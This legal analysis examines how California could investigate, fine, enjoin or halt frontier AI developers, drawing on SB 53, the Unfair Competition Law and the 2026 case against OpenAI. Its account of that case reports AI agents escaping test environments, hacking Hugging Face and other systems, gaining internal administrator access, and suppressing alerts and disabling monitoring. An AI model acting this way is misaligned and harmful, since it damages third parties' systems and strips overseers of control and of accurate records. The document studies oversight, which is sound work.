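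Once the state files its petition, the court must order the company to explain why it has not complied with the subpoena. If the subpoena was "regularly issued", section 11188 of the California Government Code requires the court to order compliance. A company that still refuses risks punishment for contempt.

The time this takes varies widely. In *Brovelli*, the deputy attorney general issued the subpoena on December 14, 1960, and had a court order for the documents by January 4. The trial court later fined the company $500 and ordered four of its officers jailed until it complied. The California Supreme Court annulled the punishment only because the state had handed its papers to a sales manager and an office manager without following the rules for serving a corporation.

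In *Jensen*, the Attorney General served subpoenas in the spring of 1976. A trial court refused to enforce them in April 1977 because it thought federal regulation of natural gas preempted the investigation. The California Supreme Court decided the case in January 1980. A frontier AI company could make a similar argument about federal AI policy. Even if the company eventually lost, a delay of nearly four years would span several generations of models.

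A company may also be able to go to federal court first. On April 29, 2026, the US Supreme Court ruled for First Choice Women's Resource Centers, a group of anti-abortion pregnancy centers that had challenged a New Jersey subpoena for donor information. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg explains in *Supreme Court Paves the Way for State Investigatory Subpoena Challenges* that recipients don't have to wait for a state court to order compliance if a demand threatens their First Amendment right of association.

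Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Sides With Anti-Abortion Centers in Subpoena Fight* (2026) reported that the justices found New Jersey had probably violated the First Amendment. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg says the Court did not decide whether the subpoena was valid. *Supreme Court's First Choice Decision May Expand Federal Court Options*, by the law firm Sidley, supports this narrower reading, describing a ruling that the anti-abortion group had suffered enough of an injury to sue.

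The decision should make little difference to a subpoena for training logs, which have nothing to do with anyone's political associations. It could matter more in an investigation of a power grab by a company's leaders. If the state asked which advocacy groups and donors had been working with the chief executive, the company or the groups could argue that the demand would scare away the groups' supporters. Investigators could reduce this risk by asking first about the model and who had access to it.

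### Lawsuits and search warrants

If the Attorney General sues, the state can use discovery to request unprivileged information relevant to the case. This includes inadmissible information that seems likely to lead to admissible evidence. The company can claim privilege, object that a request is too burdensome, or ask the judge for a protective order limiting who sees its trade secrets.

California's Code of Civil Procedure lets a party copy, test or sample the other side's property and electronically stored information. This rule is probably the state's best argument for examining a model directly. The company would object that its weights are too valuable to leave its computers, and a judge might allow tests only on the company's premises, with experts from both sides watching.

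A search warrant is the most forceful tool, but it requires a suspected crime. A judge must find probable cause based on a sworn statement, and the warrant must describe the place to search and the things to seize. In general, officers can get a warrant for evidence of a felony but not of a purely civil violation. They could seek one if an executive had directed a model to break into a rival's network, but not if her company had merely failed to follow its framework.

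The main advantage of a warrant is surprise. Agents can arrive before anyone has had time to delete logs. The company can't delay the search by challenging the warrant, but it can later ask a court to suppress the evidence or return its property.

An employee who gives her name and describes what she saw can supply much of the probable cause for a search warrant, but a judge will usually want other evidence to support an anonymous tip. Section 1042 of the Evidence Code gives the employee some protection by letting prosecutors defend the legality of a search without naming her, if the warrant is valid on its face.

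### No power to inspect a model

SB 53 grants no power to inspect a developer's premises, audit its records, or run or examine a model. Investigators can still subpoena the records behind a framework or a risk summary.

This gap matters most when the allegation concerns a model's behavior. Someone who trained a model to favor the chief executive may never have written that down, and the most direct way to check would be to give the model many requests and compare its answers. The state could argue that a subpoena for documents and "tangible things" covers the model's weights. But the company would have a serious objection, because copying the weights to a government computer would create a new opportunity to steal them. The state would also need the hardware and expertise to run the model.

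Investigators would do better to begin with test results, training records and access logs, and then question the people who worked on the model. They can't assume the logs are complete. The state's lawsuit cites an October report in which OpenAI said agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Associated Press). If a model can interfere with the record of its own conduct, testimony from the staff who watched it becomes more valuable.

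Cal OES has even less power to investigate, because SB 53 doesn't let it issue subpoenas, as some other state agencies can. The California Civil Rights Department, for example, relied on a statute that expressly lets it ask a court to enforce its demands when it filed its *Petition to Compel Compliance with Investigative Subpoena* (2023) against Tesla.

Cal OES might claim authority under section 11180 of the California Government Code, which gives "the head of each department" a general power to investigate subjects under that department's jurisdiction. The director would have to show that Cal OES counts as a department and that receiving incident reports gives it jurisdiction to investigate the companies that send them. Both points are uncertain, and a company would probably contest them.

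It would be easier for Cal OES to ask the Attorney General to issue the subpoena. The Attorney General can also ask other agencies for help investigating unlawful activity related to their work, and can share subpoenaed documents with them in confidence. Cybersecurity specialists at Cal OES could then help the state's lawyers understand access logs that Cal OES could not have demanded itself.

### How an insider's report helps

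The Attorney General can investigate without an insider, but the office then has to guess what to ask for. A subpoena for "all documents about internal use of AI" would cover much of what a frontier developer does, and the company could reasonably object that it was too indefinite.

The evaluator's report about the third model supports a much better demand. The state could ask for the access records for every unreleased model from January to May (a range wide enough to hide the date it already knows), any safety reviews completed before staff began using those models, and the drafts of the April summary to Cal OES. It could also ask the company in writing how many unreleased models its staff had used.

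Names are as useful as dates. An insider can tell investigators which engineer gave the staff access and who complained about it, so investigators can question those people directly. If the state asks only for a company witness, the company might send a well-prepared manager who knows little about the chief executive's office.

An insider can also tell the state what a company has left out. Lawyers who receive 10,000 pages may not notice that the minutes of one meeting are missing, but somebody who attended the meeting would.

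### The 2026 investigation of OpenAI

California's investigation of OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack is the best available test of these powers. On September 6, 2026, Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026) relayed Politico's report that Bonta had opened a formal investigation. Bonta said his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start", so the state had apparently tried less formal methods first. Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that several states had already written to OpenAI in August to demand transparency about the hack.

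Bonta's office served an investigative subpoena on September 30 and announced it the next day in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026). The investigation covered more than one attack. Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks* describes a broader inquiry into the cybersecurity risks of OpenAI's models. On the day of the subpoena, Bonta told a business conference that his office was looking "very closely" at both OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng, *California AG Rob Bonta 'Looking Very Closely' at OpenAI, Anthropic*, 2026).

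The Attorney General has more leverage over OpenAI than over most developers. In 2025 Bonta approved the company's restructuring under a binding agreement that, according to Shopifreaks, required an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model. The OpenAI Foundation is also a nonprofit, and the state supervises charities. Under section 12589 of the California Government Code, the Attorney General can order a person to appear, with at least 14 days' notice, in a charity investigation. The order has the force of a subpoena, though a court can change or suspend it.

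The state sued on November 16, 47 days after the subpoena, as the California Attorney General's Office announced in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). The complaint refers to "subpoenas", so the office had evidently issued at least one more. The Attorney General alleges that OpenAI had responded with only public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen communications with outsiders, which described selected incidents in general terms.

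OpenAI admitted to the state that it had more than 80 losses of control. It had publicly disclosed only 27 of them, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The state knew of more than 50 others, but says the company refused to provide detailed information about all of them. Without the details, officials can't tell whether an agent briefly reached a website it should not have or broke into a hospital's records.

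OpenAI disputes that it is uncooperative. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the company had engaged "constructively" with the Attorney General's office and would continue to do so. Pusateri also said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, and that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem every major AI lab had identified.

Both sides could be partly right. OpenAI told the state about incidents it had not disclosed to the public, and it may have had legitimate objections to some demands. But in the statement as Boone quotes it, Pusateri does not address the allegation that OpenAI handed over very little. If the state's description is accurate, the subpoenas had produced little by the time the state sued.

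The office could have asked a superior court to enforce its subpoenas. Neither Boone nor Xinhua mentions such a petition in reporting on the lawsuit, but the office may still have filed one. Suing gave the state access to discovery, which may prove more useful than a court order limited to the original subpoenas. But the state also had to make public accusations before it learned what had happened in most of the incidents.

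An insider could have helped at this stage by telling the state which incidents were the most serious and who had investigated them. Some possible witnesses have left the company. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI fired three safety employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with independent evaluators. One of them confirmed having been OpenAI's contact for outside groups reviewing the Hugging Face hack. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information. The Attorney General can subpoena former employees and question them.

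## Fines and lawsuits

If investigators confirm an insider's report, the Attorney General can ask a court to fine the company, order it to change its conduct, or both. SB 53's penalty section provides only for fines, which are small for companies of this size. When the state sued OpenAI, it used older laws that also let a judge issue orders.

### The penalty in SB 53

Under Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, a large frontier developer owes up to $1 million per violation, depending on how severe the violation is, if it does one of four things:

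- fails to publish or send a document that SB 53 requires, or produces one that does not comply with the act;
- makes a false or misleading statement that SB 53 forbids;
- fails to report a critical safety incident as the act requires;
- fails to follow its own frontier AI framework.

Only the Attorney General can seek this penalty, and only by suing in civil court.

SB 53 also binds smaller frontier developers, but they face no such fine. A company with revenue of $400 million that concealed an incident would break the law, but the state would need another statute to penalize it.

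Large developers can also break parts of SB 53 without risking a fine. For example, the penalty section in AGORA does not cover destroying redacted information before the five-year retention period ends, even though investigators might badly need that information.

The developer pays the fine, not the people who run it. If a chief executive secretly has a model trained to serve her, the company's shareholders bear the cost, and they may be among the people she deceived.

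SB 53 also has no rule for counting violations, so if a company ignores its framework for 100 days, a court could find one violation or 100. A neighboring California law on AI, in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.4*, sets a penalty of only $5,000 but makes each day a separate violation. A frontier developer would argue that legislators knew how to write such a rule and left it out of SB 53 on purpose. The argument is fairly strong, though the state could reply that courts must construe SB 53 liberally.

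Judges have little guidance on the amount either, because SB 53 refers only to severity. California's antitrust law also has a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation, but Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 16755.1* requires the court to consider factors such as how long the misconduct lasted and how persistent it was.

### What $1 million means to a frontier company

Fortune reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, which works out to about $128,000 a minute. At that rate, the company took in $1 million in just under eight minutes. A company that barely qualified as a large frontier developer, with $500 million in annual revenue, would need about 17 and a half hours.

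The company whose chief executive's staff secretly used a third model from February 2 would face a maximum fine of $2 million if the Attorney General proved two violations, breaking its framework and sending Cal OES a false summary on April 1. If a court treated each of the 98 days before the evaluator's report on May 11 as a separate breach of the framework, the maximum would rise to $99 million, or about 13 hours of revenue at Anthropic's rate. The law has no rule for counting violations, and how a court counts them could affect the fine far more than the $1 million limit on each one.

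### The Midas Project's allegation

In February 2026 the Midas Project, an outside watchdog group, made the first prominent allegation that a company had violated SB 53, accusing OpenAI of breaking its own safety commitments when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Nolan (2026) reported the dispute for Fortune in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. The dispute shows how much an SB 53 case can depend on the wording of a company's own document.

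GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework, the company's system for classifying dangerous capabilities. The framework requires special safeguards to prevent such models from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before releasing the model.

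OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. In its view, a model needs the extra safeguards only if it also has long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI said tests and its internal experts had found that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, though the company admitted it had no definitive way to measure such autonomy. It also called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had clarified it in the safety report that accompanied the model.

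The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, and that OpenAI should have fixed any ambiguity before the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

OpenAI's position has a legal weakness because SB 53's good-faith exemption covers false statements but not breaches of a framework. If the framework required the safeguards, OpenAI violated it even if its staff sincerely read it differently, although a court might consider the violation less severe if they did. The state would also have to show that the Preparedness Framework was part of the framework SB 53 required OpenAI to follow. The company's current framework under the act is a separate document, the Frontier Governance Framework.

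An insider could have helped a great deal here, because outsiders had only the published text. An employee would know whether the safety team had always read the rule as OpenAI did or adopted that reading as the release date approached.

The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws on AI, but would not confirm or deny an investigation. It does not appear to have taken any public action on the allegation since. An investigation can end without an announcement, so the lack of public action doesn't mean the office rejected the allegation.

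### The Unfair Competition Law

The Unfair Competition Law is older and much broader than SB 53. The state can use it to seek an injunction and penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, according to the California Attorney General's *Civil Fraud*. Because the law forbids unlawful practices, the state can base a claim on a breach of another statute. A smaller developer that concealed an incident could therefore face penalties under this law, even though SB 53 sets none for smaller developers.

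The state can combine the two laws. In the 2007 text on Justia, the Unfair Competition Law's remedies can be added to those of other laws unless a statute expressly provides otherwise. SB 53 also preserves existing remedies. A false statement about catastrophic risk could bring a large developer a fine 400 times as large under SB 53 as under the Unfair Competition Law.

District attorneys and some county lawyers can also seek penalties under the older law, according to Counsel Stack's *California Statutes* (2026). SB 53 reserves only its own penalty for the Attorney General, so a district attorney could plausibly sue over the same breach for $2,500. A company would object that legislators wanted a single enforcer for frontier AI. If the Attorney General declined to act, an insider with evidence of a violation might still take it to a district attorney, and the general whistleblower law would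 protect her.

A court can also order restitution, which requires a company to return money it wrongly obtained. Private plaintiffs can get restitution and injunctions but not damages or civil penalties, according to the California Attorney General's *Elder Abuse Laws*. If a company sold a model as impartial while secretly training it to favor the chief executive, customers might get their money back. People the model manipulated would get no restitution if they hadn't paid for the model.

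A penalty of $2,500 can still add up to a large sum. The California Attorney General's complaint in *People v. Hyundai* describes the penalties as mandatory "for each act of unfair competition", and a business can commit many such acts. In 2022 the California Court of Appeal upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The trial court had set the penalty at $1,250 per violation, so the total represents roughly 240,000 violations of the Unfair Competition Law and the state's false advertising law.

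### Public nuisance

A public nuisance is a condition that harms or seriously disturbs a whole community or a considerable number of people. The usual examples are physical, such as a factory that pollutes a river. The state can ask a court to order those responsible to end the hazard (called abatement), and sometimes to pay for the work. In 2017 the California Court of Appeal largely upheld an order that former makers of lead paint pay to remove it from older homes. Three companies later settled for $305 million.

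A public nuisance claim may be useful when an insider can describe a danger but no violation, because a nuisance doesn't have to break a specific statute or threaten more than 50 deaths. The state must still show a substantial and unreasonable interference with the public's rights. An experimental model that keeps escaping and attacking outside computers might qualify, but a model that executives use for lawful political persuasion almost certainly would not.

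| | SB 53 penalty | Unfair Competition Law | Public nuisance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible defendants | Large frontier developers | Any person or business | Anyone responsible for the hazard |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $2,500 per violation | None |
| Court orders | Not mentioned | Injunction and restitution | Abatement |

### The November 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI

California used both older laws against OpenAI. On November 16, 2026, Bonta sued OpenAI's nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, and its business, OpenAI Group PBC, in San Francisco Superior Court. The complaint names no executive, but it lists "Does 1-100", placeholders that let the state add defendants as it identifies them.

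According to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026), Florida's June 1 lawsuit over ChatGPT named chief executive Sam Altman personally, along with five OpenAI entities, and asked for up to $10,000 per violation. California's Unfair Competition Law applies to "any person", so Bonta could have tried something similar. To succeed, he would have needed evidence of what Altman personally did or approved, which an insider might have.

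The California Attorney General mainly alleges that OpenAI knew its experimental models were dangerous and tested them without adequate safeguards. The state alleges that in the weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had already left the test environment and were misusing other people's computers.

The state also alleges that the attack was one of many. It describes intrusions into databases of widely used code and foreign governments' health databases, and an attack in which agents gained administrator access to critical systems inside OpenAI. Repeated attacks make it harder for OpenAI to answer the nuisance claim by arguing that a single attack, now over, is not a continuing hazard.

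In its Unfair Competition Law case, the state alleges in part that OpenAI deceived the public by promising secure test environments and constant oversight while removing safeguards from its experimental models and ignoring its own internal policies. The state only has to prove that these promises were likely to mislead the public, not that OpenAI meant to deceive anyone.

The complaint quotes a warning from current and former employees, apparently a public statement, about "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term." The state uses the warning to argue that controls are urgent, and the passage doesn't tie the employees to any particular incident. A general warning like this can help the state explain why a case matters, but to prove the case, the state needs details, such as who saw the first signs of an escape and whom they told.

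The state wants abatement, an injunction, civil penalties and other equitable relief. According to Boone, it also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the risky practices. This could cost OpenAI far more than the penalties, but the amount would be hard to establish. OpenAI could argue that experimental models earned nothing, and the state could respond that the experiments helped OpenAI build the products it sells. Barmann (2026) writes in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* that the state is seeking monetary damages, but the complaint's title does not mention them.

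### OpenAI's response

OpenAI's objection that the state singled it out has some support. According to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026), METR and similar groups have told Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models during tests, or on written instructions to restrain them. But a common practice can still be unreasonable, and the state could sue other companies later.

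The company also points to the safeguards it has added since July. In August it announced more isolated test environments, less internet access, tighter control of model weights and more monitoring of its models' reasoning, according to *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI* (2026). A spokesperson told Boone that OpenAI had also created a framework for identifying when agents depart from the company's instructions or goals. OpenAI can reasonably argue that these measures make a court order unnecessary now. The state can reply that OpenAI itself reported in October that agents could disable monitoring.

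OpenAI's August statement may also help the state. The company wrote that its models can exploit weaknesses across several computer systems "absent sufficient safeguards", which is close to what Bonta has to prove about the danger.

### Why the state did not sue under SB 53's penalty section

The complaint's caption cites only the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute, not SB 53. SB 53 could still matter, because a violation of it can count as an unlawful business practice. If the internal policies OpenAI allegedly ignored include its frontier AI framework, ignoring them would also violate SB 53. Its allegedly misleading promises might violate the act too, if they concerned catastrophic risk.

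Bonta's office does not appear to have explained its choice, but several reasons are likely. Cal OES had said that the Hugging Face hack was not reportable, so seeking a fine for failing to report it would have been awkward for the state. Proving a breach of the framework or a forbidden statement would have meant arguing over whether the danger was catastrophic in the statute's narrow sense, which the older laws do not require.

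The main reason is probably that the state wants OpenAI to change how it tests models. SB 53's penalty section provides no way to order this, but both older laws do. The state may also have wanted to avoid a dispute over whether federal law displaces SB 53. It could still ask the court to let it add an SB 53 claim if discovery turns up a clear violation.

### How large the penalties could be

If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, roughly one for each loss of control that OpenAI has admitted, the maximum penalty of $2,500 per violation would total $400,000, which a company with Anthropic's revenue takes in about every three minutes.

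A court could count violations very differently. The Unfair Competition Law penalizes business practices, so losing control of an agent is not necessarily a violation in itself. A judge might reduce the total penalty by treating the whole testing program as one unfair practice, or by deciding that the two defendants share responsibility for a single set of violations.

Other ways of counting violations would raise the penalty. At $2,500 each, the 17,600 hacking actions in the Hugging Face attack would come to $44 million for one defendant. If the court focused on deception, it might count the people who saw OpenAI's misleading promises, which could be a very large number given how many people use ChatGPT. The state could also have sought a further $2,500 per violation for false advertising under *Business and Professions Code section 17536* (Public.Law), but the caption does not cite that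 law.

The likely penalty therefore depends heavily on what the state can prove about OpenAI's public statements. An employee who knew that managers had approved a safety claim they believed to be false could affect the penalty much more than one who had discovered an 81st loss of control.

### Whether publicity and court orders deter more than fines

Fines of a few million dollars are unlikely to change the plans of a company that takes in billions. Bad publicity can drive away customers, investors and staff, and a court order can directly interfere with the company's work. Both may therefore deter frontier companies more than fines do, unless courts count violations in the thousands.

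Bonta has used publicity. He announced his lawsuit against OpenAI at a press conference and wrote in his weekly newsletter that the company had "put growth and speed ahead of safety", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). He has also made demands in public without suing. In the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*, his office accused xAI of breaking several laws, including the Unfair Competition Law, after people used its model Grok to make sexualized images of women and children. The office gave the company five days to confirm what it was doing about the problem.

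OpenAI's behavior gives the theory some support. The company announced its new safeguards in August, after the hack became a scandal but before Bonta announced a formal investigation and long before any court could fine it. But Bonta's office said it had been involved from the start, and OpenAI had its own reasons to stop its agents from attacking other companies, so it is impossible to tell how much publicity contributed. An earlier public accusation, made by the Midas Project in February, had not led OpenAI to concede anything.

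Unlike a fine, publicity harms a company before anyone has proved the allegations, and an insider can be mistaken. If the Attorney General publicizes a false report, the company may never fully recover its reputation, and officials may be slower to trust the next employee who calls.

Publicity and fines are weakest against leaders who are trying to seize power. An executive who expects to soon control a government has little reason to fear bad headlines, and her company would pay any fine under SB 53. She has more to fear from a court order that binds her personally, because a judge can jail her for defying it, or from a criminal prosecution if she has committed a crime. Both require the state to learn of the plan while it can still stop it, so an early report from an insider may be more useful than a large penalty afterward.

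## Whether California can halt a model or remove an executive

SB 53 gives neither the Attorney General nor Cal OES the power to stop a company from training a model, take a model off the market or dismiss anyone. The enacted text on AGORA allows Cal OES to receive, review and forward reports, and the Attorney General to sue for a fine.

SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required more. Before training a covered model, a developer would have needed a way to carry out a "full shutdown", ending the training and operation of every copy the developer controlled. The bill would also have barred developers from using or releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to the California Legislature. Even so, the company would have controlled the shutdown, and the Attorney General would have needed a court order to force one.

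California moves faster against companies that need its permission to operate. In October 2023, the Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the permits of Cruise, a driverless taxi company, with immediate effect, 22 days after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. The department had no power to remove Cruise's chief executive, but he resigned within a month. Frontier developers need no permit to train or sell a model, so the state can't stop them by suspending one. An official who wants to halt a model has to adapt a power that legislators created for another purpose.

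### Restraining orders and injunctions

An injunction under the Unfair Competition Law is the most realistic way to stop a model. The law covers anyone who "engages, has engaged, or proposes to engage" in unfair competition, so the state can seek an injunction before any harm occurs. A judge could also order a company to follow its own framework, because a breach of SB 53 can count as an unlawful practice.

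If a chief executive's staff secretly used a third model without the review that her company's framework requires, the state could ask a judge to forbid all use of that model until the company finished the review. Such an order would halt the model, at least for a while, and the state would not have to prove that a catastrophe was near.

The state can ask for three kinds of order:

| Order | What the state must show | Likely time |
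|---|---|---|
| Temporary restraining order | Serious harm is likely before the judge can hold a full hearing | A day or two |
| Preliminary injunction | The state will probably win, and waiting would do more harm than the order | Weeks or months |
| Permanent injunction | The company broke the law and may do so again | Often years |

If a judge issues a restraining order without notice to the company, a hearing must normally follow within 15 days, or 22 for good cause. A frontier developer's losses could be very large if the order turns out to be wrong, but the state, unlike most private plaintiffs, does not have to post a bond to cover them.

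The state has another advantage when it asks for a preliminary injunction under a statute that expressly allows injunctions. The California Supreme Court held in *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983) that if a public agency shows it will probably win such a case, the judge presumes that the public's interest outweighs the defendant's. The company can overcome this presumption by showing that the order would do it grave or irreparable harm, and the judge then compares the actual harms. A developer could easily show such harm if the order took its main product off the market, but less easily if the order covered only one unreleased model that a few people were using.

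A preliminary injunction can take months, long enough that a developer could finish training a model. Together with three cities, Xavier Becerra, then Attorney General and now governor-elect, sued Uber and Lyft on May 5, 2020, for treating their drivers as contractors. A judge granted a preliminary injunction on August 10, 97 days later, but put it on hold so the companies could appeal. The California Court of Appeal upheld it on October 22. Twelve days later voters passed a ballot measure that exempted the companies, and the injunction never took effect. The state faced these delays even though nobody seriously disputed what the companies were doing.

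The wording of an order can affect whether an appeal delays it. In California, an appeal usually suspends an order that compels a company to do something, but not one that only forbids something. The state would therefore do better to ask a judge to forbid the use of a model than to order the company to dismantle it.

The state's biggest problem is proof, because a judge needs sworn statements from people with personal knowledge. An anonymous call to the hotline is not a sworn statement. The evaluator who reported the third model could sign one, but only by giving up her anonymity. Without her, the state might have only its investigators' suspicions, while the company could submit statements from a dozen of its own engineers that the model was safe.

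A company might also argue that a model's output is speech and that an order blocking the model's release violates the First Amendment. This argument would be much weaker if the order only stopped agents from attacking other people's computers.

Judges generally prefer narrow orders, so the state is more likely to get a ban on one kind of test than a ban on a model. In its pending lawsuit against OpenAI, the state asks for an injunction over how the company tests its models. No judge appears to have ruled on that request yet.

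### The governor's emergency powers

The governor can act without a judge under the California Emergency Services Act, which the state used to respond to wildfires and the COVID-19 pandemic. The governor can proclaim a state of emergency over conditions of "extreme peril to the safety of persons and property" that are likely to be too much for local authorities. The act gives examples, including fires, epidemics and cyberterrorism, and also covers "other conditions".

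If escaped AI agents were shutting down hospitals, the governor could very probably proclaim an emergency. An insider's warning that a model might do this would be a weaker basis for a proclamation. The act allows a proclamation for an area that is only likely to be affected, but there must still be a peril. The company would argue that one employee's concern doesn't establish that a peril exists.

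During an emergency, the governor can use all of the state's police power (its general authority to protect health and safety) within the area the proclamation covers. The governor can issue orders with the force of law and commandeer private property, but the state must pay the property's reasonable value. Disobeying an order is a misdemeanor. In *Newsom v. Superior Court* (2021), the California Court of Appeal held that the California Emergency Services Act lets a governor make new rules during an emergency as well as suspend existing ones.

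The act doesn't mention AI models, and no governor appears to have used it against one. But its language is broad enough for a governor to order a company to stop running a model during an attack. A court would probably be reluctant to interfere while the attack continued.

Cal OES cannot proclaim a state of emergency. Once the governor proclaims one, the office coordinates other state agencies, and the governor can assign it some of the emergency powers. The staff who receive incident reports under SB 53 could therefore help enforce a shutdown. An employee's warning could also lead to a proclamation if the Attorney General forwarded it to the governor.

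These powers apply only in California, and companies run their models in data centers in many places. An order to engineers in San Francisco might be enough if they could stop the model remotely. If the company's leaders had moved a copy of the weights to another state and were determined to keep using it, the order would probably fail. The governor must end the emergency as soon as possible, and the Legislature can end it sooner. The act does not let the governor dismiss a company's executives.

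### The charity that controls OpenAI

The Attorney General has additional power over OpenAI because a charity, the OpenAI Foundation, controls its business. California law makes the Attorney General responsible for protecting charitable assets and ensuring that charities follow their stated purposes. That responsibility extends to charities from other states that do business or hold assets in California, according to the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the agreement under which Bonta allowed OpenAI to restructure.

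Bonta's office had investigated the plans for a year and a half, as he said in the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025). On October 27, 2025, he agreed not to object, in return for a list of commitments. Several of them concern who can stop a model or replace the people in charge:

- The foundation's board alone appoints the directors of the business and can remove them.
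- On safety and security issues, the directors of the business must consider only OpenAI's mission, and not the financial interests of shareholders.
- The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards, up to halting a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release.
- The foundation must give the Attorney General advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority. It must also give 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control or to moving either headquarters out of California.

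The people who can halt a model or remove directors at OpenAI all work within the company, and the Attorney General cannot tell them what to do. The office can raise an insider's warning with them, because senior managers must be available to meet with it every quarter, or more often if needed. If OpenAI breaks the agreement, for example by ignoring an order from the committee, the Attorney General can take OpenAI to the San Francisco Superior Court.

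Robert Bartlett, a law professor at Stanford, said the deal was meant to give the committee a "pretty active role," according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). Critics doubted this, including Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen, who called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025).

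Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model and had met no resistance. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by critics of the restructuring, reports this testimony but notes that OpenAI has not explained when or why the committee acted. Companies often delay products, so two delays do not show that the committee could stop a release the chief executive was determined to make.

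The same critics found no sign that the committee, whose members serve part-time, has its own staff. They also could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the escapes that preceded the Hugging Face hack. In September 2026, Kolter was still the only foundation director who did not also sit on the business's board. The agreement required a second such director by late October.

The agreement expressly mentions halting a release, but that would not stop an executive from misusing a model she never planned to release. A separate clause gives the committee the right to approve the company's safety practices in "model development and deployment", which could cover internal use. OpenAI has not published the contract that defines this right.

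An insider's evidence might also reopen the deal. Bonta's agreement not to object depends on OpenAI having given his office accurate information and left out nothing material. If an employee could prove that the company had concealed something important, the Attorney General would have a reason to go back to court, although a judge would be reluctant to unwind a restructuring that investors had relied on for more than a year.

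### Removing directors, and what Delaware changes

If OpenAI's foundation were a California corporation, the Attorney General could ask a court to remove its directors. Section 5223 of the Corporations Code allows this for fraud, dishonesty, gross abuse of authority or breach of certain duties, and the court can bar a removed director from returning.

Section 5223 probably doesn't apply, however, because the foundation is a Delaware corporation. Under the internal affairs doctrine, courts generally apply the law of the state of incorporation to disputes about a corporation's governance, including its directors' duties. The 2025 agreement also defines the directors' duties by Delaware law.

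California could argue that directors who misuse charitable assets in the state must answer to its courts even if their organization is incorporated elsewhere. Opponents of the restructuring made a similar argument in a petition to Bonta. In a May letter to his office, OpenAI (2025) acknowledged the dispute over the doctrine and the reach of his authority but did not respond in detail. No court appears to have settled the question for OpenAI, and litigating it could take months in a suit to remove its directors.

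Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, is better placed to bring such a suit, because Delaware's courts supervise corporations chartered there. She imposed her own conditions on OpenAI's restructuring, including advance notice of significant governance changes, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

Removing the foundation's directors would not by itself remove the chief executive. Their replacements would have to appoint new directors of the business, who could then dismiss him. OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in November 2023, but nearly all the company's employees threatened to leave, and he returned within five days. The board had clear legal authority to fire him, so a state official with a weaker legal claim and no support among the staff could expect even more resistance.

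The Attorney General's power to supervise charities does not apply to an ordinary company. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and Delaware law lets only stockholders sue to enforce that purpose. Even for companies incorporated in California, the statute on removing directors for misconduct relies on shareholders to sue, and they must hold at least 10% of the shares. An insider at such a company may get further by taking evidence to its board or large investors, but SB 53 would not protect a report to an investor.

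Under the Unfair Competition Law, the Attorney General can ask a judge for an injunction that binds an executive personally. It might forbid the executive to give orders about a certain model or to use the company's computers without supervision. A judge can also appoint a receiver, an outsider who takes control of a business or its property. That would come closest to removing a company's leaders, but a judge would be very unlikely to do it to a working company unless its leaders had defied earlier orders.

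### Dissolution and prosecution

The Attorney General can sue to dissolve a California corporation that has seriously violated the laws governing corporations or fraudulently abused its powers. If the company can correct the problem, it gets 30 days' notice to do so. The statute covers only corporations formed in California, which excludes OpenAI and Anthropic. Dissolution is also a poor way to stop a model, because a dissolved company sells its assets to pay its debts, and the model might go to a new owner since the weights could be the company's most valuable asset.

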